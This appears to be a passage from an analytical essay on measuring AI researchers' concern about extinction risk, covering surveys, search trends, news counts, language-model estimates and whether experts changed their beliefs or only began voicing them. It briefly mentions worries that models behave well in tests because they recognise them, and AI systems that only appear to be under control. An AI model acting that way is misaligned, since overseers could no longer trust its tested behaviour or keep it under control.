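Company and government money is harder to add up. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biological defence, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, and by November the foundation hadn't published a list of grants. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British safety and security researchers $250 million of computing over five years, but that figure is Nvidia's own valuation of its product. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. The fund includes contributions from companies and philanthropists, so adding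 it to Manifund's list would count some money twice. Two US federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and robustness. None of these sums is broken down to separate existential risk from ordinary security.

### News and search attention

No data series tracks attention to AI extinction as carefully as the existing series track papers, and the tools for building one are easy to misread. Google Trends, the most popular, divides searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then rescales the results so that the busiest moment equals 100. The first step corrects for growth in total searches. The second makes every value relative to the highest point on its own chart. If the share of searches for "AI extinction" peaked in 2023 and then reached five times that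 level in September 2026, the old peak would drop from 100 to 20 on a new chart. Someone who compared a chart saved in 2024 with a new one would see two peaks of 100 and wrongly conclude that interest had only returned to its earlier level.

Searches may also become a worse measure over time, because people who wonder whether AI will kill everyone can now ask a chatbot instead.

Researchers can count news articles that mention both AI and human extinction, but they need to compare that count with the number of articles about AI and with the total number of articles. Suppose a newspaper's AI coverage includes 50 articles that mention extinction out of 1,000 in one year, and 150 out of 5,000 a few years later. The number mentioning extinction has tripled, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 3% because coverage of other aspects of AI grew faster. If the newspaper's total output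 stayed the same, their share of all its articles has tripled.

Article counts have other faults. Hundreds of outlets may reprint one agency report about one resignation, so a count of separate events or separate people quoted would be more informative. An article that ridicules fear of extinction also contains the same keywords as one that endorses it. Shendruk's attack on "extinction math", for example, would rightly count as coverage of AI extinction, but it doesn't support the idea. Nor do article counts measure whether either kind of coverage changes anyone's beliefs.

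Polls offer a rough substitute, though they measure attention to AI in general. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI was 12% in Monmouth's 2015 poll and about half in Pew's 2025 survey. The questions differ, but a gap this wide must mostly reflect a real increase in attention.

### Asking language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives an unusual summary of what people have written about the risk. It reports how 241 language models answered the main AI Impacts extinction question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

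The 241 models come from 33 developers, who train them on much of the same text. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared training text, and their answers should not be counted as those of 241 new experts. Kauk warns that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and that the training data may have included the survey question and its published results. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, so the study partly measures how well known the earlier surveys are.

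Unlike the researchers, the models were also given descriptions of four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that only appear to be under control. These descriptions may have influenced the number, and no model was tested without them.

At best, the 10% weakly reflects written opinion. People who worry about extinction probably write about it far more than people who never think about it, and developers' later training also shapes how a model discusses the subject. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, although they presumably draw on similar writing. Newer models didn't give clearly higher estimates than older ones, so the study offers no sign that people's writing has become more alarmed.

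## Testing whether expert belief changed or only its expression

Experts have warned about extinction in public far more often since 2022, yet the average answer to the main AI Impacts extinction question barely moved between 2022 and 2023. At least three things could explain the rise in public warnings. Many experts may already have been worried and only later said so (disclosure). Experts who weren't worried may have changed their minds (conversion). Or few individuals may have changed, but worried people joined the field and unworried people left it (turnover).

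If disclosure is the main explanation, concern was already common among researchers when most outsiders thought it fringe. Conversion would mean something persuaded people who had known the field for years, which is at least weak evidence about the risk itself. If the cause is turnover, the rise in concern mostly reflects who chooses to work in AI.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Disclosure | Conversion | Turnover |
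|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers from one survey to the next | Flat, while named warnings rise | Rise | Rise |
| The same people asked twice | Flat | Rise | Flat |
| Newcomers and veterans in one survey | No particular gap | No particular gap | Newcomers more worried |
| Guesses about colleagues' worry, before the warnings | Too low | About right | About right |

The explanations can all be partly true, and they can also cancel out. Take a field that nobody leaves, and let *n* be the share of its members who have joined since the last survey. Then

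change in average = (1 − *n*) × (change among those who stayed) + *n* × (newcomers' average − old average)

A repeated cross-section measures only the total change in the average estimate. If 30% of researchers are new, those who stayed raised their estimates by 3 points, and the newcomers' average is 7 points below the old average, the total change is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. The average can therefore stay flat even if the researchers who stayed changed their views quite a lot, and only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, would reveal that change.

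### Anonymous and named answers

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 48% of the 559 people who answered the overall-outcome question (about 268 people) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Most of the field never answered the survey. Just over 100 AI professors had signed the extinction statement when it launched in May 2023. Many of the 268 were presumably students, so the two groups differ, but the statement's organisers could probably have found 100 or so signatories without anyone changing their mind.

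People who already agree can all start speaking within days of each other if each has been waiting for others to speak too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that everyone else knows it.

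Suppose 100 researchers are worried about AI existential risk. Four will speak out regardless, 10 will speak once 5 people have, 20 more once 15 have, and 30 more once 35 have. With only four speaking, nobody joins them. But if one of the remaining 36 also speaks out, the total rises from 5 to 15, then 35, then 65. The number of researchers speaking publicly would grow about sixteenfold without any of them changing their beliefs.

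Even anonymous answers are an imperfect record of private belief. Michael and colleagues, who surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022, thought their results reflected something "between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because people may agree with a statement to side with a camp. A survey team could measure the gap between private and public answers by telling a random half of respondents that it will publish their answers with their names. If the gap narrowed from year to year while the anonymous half's answers stayed flat, that would be very good evidence that respondents had become more open about their beliefs without changing them.

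### Researchers who answered twice

In late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them could be matched to usable forecasts from 2016. In 2016, these 49 had collectively given a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062, and in 2019 they gave the same chance by 2076.

Meanwhile, a fresh sample of conference authors gave 2060, close to the 2058 that the team calculated for everyone in the 2016 survey. (The 2061 date above comes from a different way of averaging.) The shift in the panel was not statistically significant, but if it was real, individuals became more sceptical while the cross-sectional estimates barely changed. Another caveat is that the fresh sample was asked about a slightly easier milestone, machines that outperform people at over 90% of economically relevant tasks.

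The 2019 survey offers less on existential risk. Both groups answered the overall-outcome question, and the team pooled their 373 answers after finding no significant difference between the groups' average outlooks. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, with no separate figure for how individuals had changed. The team also scored each person's outlook on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good". The average was 0.59, against 0.52 in 2016, so if anything, researchers had become a little more hopeful. Nearly everyone in the 2016 survey had answered the same question, so the same people's answers on risk from both years should still exist. Comparing them would take little effort and would be useful even with so few people.

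How few is easy to calculate. Suppose a third of a panel crosses the 10% line between surveys, some upwards and some downwards. The margin of error on the net change is roughly

2 × √(number who crossed) / (number in the panel)

With 49 people, about 16 cross and the margin is 16 percentage points. Only a huge shift in opinion would be visible.

AI Impacts could build a much better panel by going back to the 2,778 people who answered in 2023. If they replied and matched at the 2019 rates, the panel would have about 390 members and a margin of about 6 points. As in any panel, some people would still drop out. In 2019, 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied there gave higher risk estimates than others, so a panel with the same imbalance would underrepresent a relatively worried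 group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts repeatedly, but it began in 2025, so it has no baseline from before ChatGPT. An early dispute about LEAP shows how easily experts' own beliefs can be confused with their predictions of what others will believe. Members were asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected the wording after readers objected. To test whether experts have become more willing to disclose their beliefs, LEAP would need to ask members separately for their own estimate of the risk and their guess at other members' estimates.

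### Newcomers and veterans

The 2023 AI Impacts survey results are somewhat consistent with concern rising through turnover among researchers. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Average concern should rise gradually as the more experienced, less concerned researchers retire.

Anyone with 20 years of experience in 2023 had started by 2003, so a single survey can't show whether people worry less as their careers go on or whether that generation always worried less. Repeatedly surveying people who entered the field in the same years would help separate these explanations.

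Turnover among researchers is too slow to explain a change within one year. The number of accepted papers at ten leading AI conferences grew by about 32% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the number of researchers grew as fast, about a quarter of them would be new after a year. Even if newcomers were ten percentage points more likely to be concerned than existing researchers, the share of researchers who are concerned would rise by only two or three points. Over a decade, the effect could be several times larger.

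Turnover matters much more inside AI companies. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had about 5,600 staff by the summer of 2026, so most must have joined after ChatGPT's release. When hundreds of them sign a statement, the company may have persuaded them or attracted people who were already worried. Surveying new employees in their first week and again a year later could distinguish the two.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

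Worried researchers who keep quiet look unworried to their colleagues. So if experts only became more willing to express concern they already had, researchers asked before 2023 how many of their peers were concerned should have underestimated the number.

Michael and colleagues collected the right kind of data at a good time, in May and June 2022. After each group of statements, they asked respondents to guess what share of active researchers in the field would agree, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Comparing these guesses with the actual answers can reveal opinions that researchers hold but rarely voice. For example, 67% agreed that most work in their field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had guessed. The comparison can also reveal views that seem common because a minority is loud. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods would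 solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did.

Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed with the statement about AI catastrophe. If worry had been widespread but hidden, respondents should have guessed that far fewer agreed, perhaps 15%, which would have made the field look far more united than it was. But Michael and colleagues found only two statements on which opinion was noticeably more divided than respondents had expected, and both were about how to build language systems.

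The accuracy of the average guess is only weak evidence against disclosure, because people who have no idea tend to choose the middle. Suppose half the respondents picked the 40–60% band for this reason and the other half guessed 22% on average. The overall average would be 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 22 = 36%, which is exactly right, even though half the respondents had badly underestimated their colleagues' worry. The full distribution of guesses is therefore a better test than the average.

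Other evidence is mixed. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was, the opposite of what we would expect if people were hiding their worry. A reader of *Existential risk from AI survey results* had expected the 44 people surveyed to give substantially lower estimates than they did, which fits hidden worry, but this is one person's guess about a small group.

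Confidence doesn't seem to make such guesses better. The respondents who told Michael and colleagues that they were completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, and the slightly confident missed by 18.5. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was describing conversations rather than guessing when he wrote that senior people admit to fear in private. But he can only have talked to a small share of the industry, and worried people may have sought each other out.

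### Hinton, Bengio and other changes of mind

The best-known converts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. That July, Bengio told a US Senate committee that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it might be only years or a couple of decades away.

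For both Hinton and Bengio, the largest documented change was about timing. Hinton was already pessimistic about control in 2015, when The New Yorker reported him as saying that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Bengio has said he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but thought there was plenty of time. In 2023, both came to think that arguments they already knew applied to machines they might live to see.

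An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in AI gives a similar account in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The researcher had always believed that some computational processes could lead humanity to "a bad or nonexistent future", but had expected language models to prove limited and clearly safe, as earlier kinds of AI had. Language models still learn far less efficiently than people do, but the researcher no longer thinks this limits the danger much, and now also fears that models behave well in tests because they recognise the tests.

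These are real changes of mind, so at least some experts changed what they believe and not only what they say. But they don't show whether the average level of concern changed. Suppose 3% of 20,000 researchers became much more worried in a year and another 3% became much less worried. The average might not change, but journalists would have 600 newly worried researchers to interview. The 600 who became less worried would interest journalists less, and few of them would write personal statements about it.

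Hinton and Bengio are also unusual because, as famous scientists near the end of their careers, they risk less by speaking than a doctoral student does, and strangers constantly ask for their opinions. Their changes of mind may have mattered mainly because they made it respectable for others to admit worries they already had. In that case, many more people would have begun to express existing worries than changed their minds.

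### The warnings of September 2026

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) quotes Coxon's resignation message, in which he wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Leaving a well-paid job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so the resignation is strong evidence that he meant it, but it doesn't show when he came to believe it. He may already have been worried when he joined OpenAI, or he may have become worried because of what he saw there.

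Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, but insisted that the company was trying its best. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

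Both men had written about AI safety years before their 2026 warnings. Christiano co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on the subject with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Hubinger led another paper in 2019. In 2022, Michael and colleagues cited both papers when listing reasons to fear an AI catastrophe. The 2026 warnings therefore don't show that either man went from unconcerned to concerned, although Christiano's "very near term" may well reflect a new view about timing.

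Some of the estimates that researchers have given under their own names had already appeared in anonymous surveys. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of respondents asked the main extinction question had anonymously given at least 10%. Kauk's summary of the same answers implies that about one respondent in twenty, or some 66 people, gave 70% or more.

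Hubinger's deadline makes his estimate more extreme. The average forecast in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28% by 2036. If only such machines could kill everyone, a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 would require at least a 36% chance that they do so soon after arriving (0.10 / 0.28). Respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, with no deadline. So Hubinger wasn't just stating publicly what the average researcher had reported anonymously three years earlier.

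Estimates from named experts haven't all risen, though. Hinton gave a range of 10–20% on BBC radio in December 2024. He gave the same range in August 2026 and called any such number a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

There was also new evidence that could have changed people's minds. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the sudden public alarm to a series of incidents as well as to the researchers' warnings. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, wrote that the speed of progress kept surprising her no matter how often she updated her predictions. She was directly reporting that her beliefs had changed, though only about speed.

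The dates fit experts disclosing views they already held better than a sudden change of belief. Seven weeks passed between the Hugging Face disclosure and Coxon's resignation, and then Hubinger and Christiano both spoke within about two days. Several experts are unlikely to have reached a new view of human extinction in the same 48 hours. They may have changed their minds during the summer and waited for someone else to go first, in which case both their beliefs and their willingness to speak changed. Speaking up had become much easier by 28 September, when AI pioneers and executives issued a statement warning of an "intelligence explosion" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

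### The researcher survey of November 2026

Repeating a survey of the wider field is the obvious way to check whether its views had changed. In early November, Sandle took the survey mentioned earlier, in which a majority supported slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

That majority and the 35% of AI Impacts respondents who preferred slower progress in 2023 don't establish a trend, because the earlier question wasn't limited to frontier systems. A researcher who wants faster progress on medical AI but is nervous about the largest models could belong to the 38% who preferred faster progress in 2023 and to the majority in 2026 without changing their mind. If about two-fifths of that 38%, or three-fifths of the 27% who were content with the current speed, already wanted slower progress on frontier systems in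 2023, that would be enough to account for the difference between 35% and 51%.

Differences in who replied could have the same effect. In the odds formula used earlier to test for selective replies, 35% corresponds to odds of 0.54 and 51% to 1.04. If researchers who want a slowdown were about twice as likely, relative to their colleagues, to answer the newer survey as the older one, the newer survey would show a majority even if opinion in the field had not moved. For a real comparison, a survey team would have to repeat the 2023 question word for word, invite authors from the same six venues and publish the response rate.

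I would be surprised if none of the difference were real, after a year of incidents and resignations.

 The two numbers still can't show how much of it is.

### The case that only expression changed

Supporters of the view that only expression changed can point out that public warnings multiplied through 2023, while average answers to repeated anonymous questions about the size of the risk stayed flat or fell. Rounding can't explain this, because it could keep the medians flat but not the means. Around half of the field's anonymous respondents were already putting the risk at 10% or more when few researchers said so in public. The 2019 survey found no earlier growth in worry, and the most prominent people voicing concern in September 2026 had published their concerns years before.

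If many researchers had been hiding their worry, language-processing researchers should have been surprised in 2022 by how common it was among their colleagues. On average they apparently weren't, which weakens the case that the worry was hidden. Perhaps it was never secret, and researchers had no reason to raise it until reporters and politicians began to ask.

### The case that belief changed and the median missed it

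Answers to the overall-outcome question assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so they can miss changes in belief about when it will arrive. For example, a researcher might always think such machines would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, but raise their estimate of the chance that the machines arrive by 2045 from 20% to 50%. Their estimate of the risk from machines that arrive by then would rise from 2% to 5%, but their survey answer would still be 10%.

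Hinton's change of mind was largely of this kind, and it might barely have shown up in the survey. Others changed their minds too, with the average forecast for high-level machine intelligence moving thirteen years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Many researchers came to see a danger they had thought remote as one that could arrive during their careers, which is a change of belief and also a good reason to start talking about it.

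A change in belief is the more convincing account of the year after ChatGPT, but only for timing. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, and some who had long thought it dangerous began to say so.

### How far the evidence reaches after 2023

Later surveys can't extend the comparison. O'Donovan and colleagues used a different question, as did *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute collected its 2026 estimates in May and June, before the Hugging Face disclosure and the September warnings.

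The unpublished 2024 survey by AI Impacts could show whether worry grew in the second year after ChatGPT, but its results would predate the events of 2026 by well over a year. No one has yet tested whether the warnings of 2026 reflect a wider change of mind among AI researchers.
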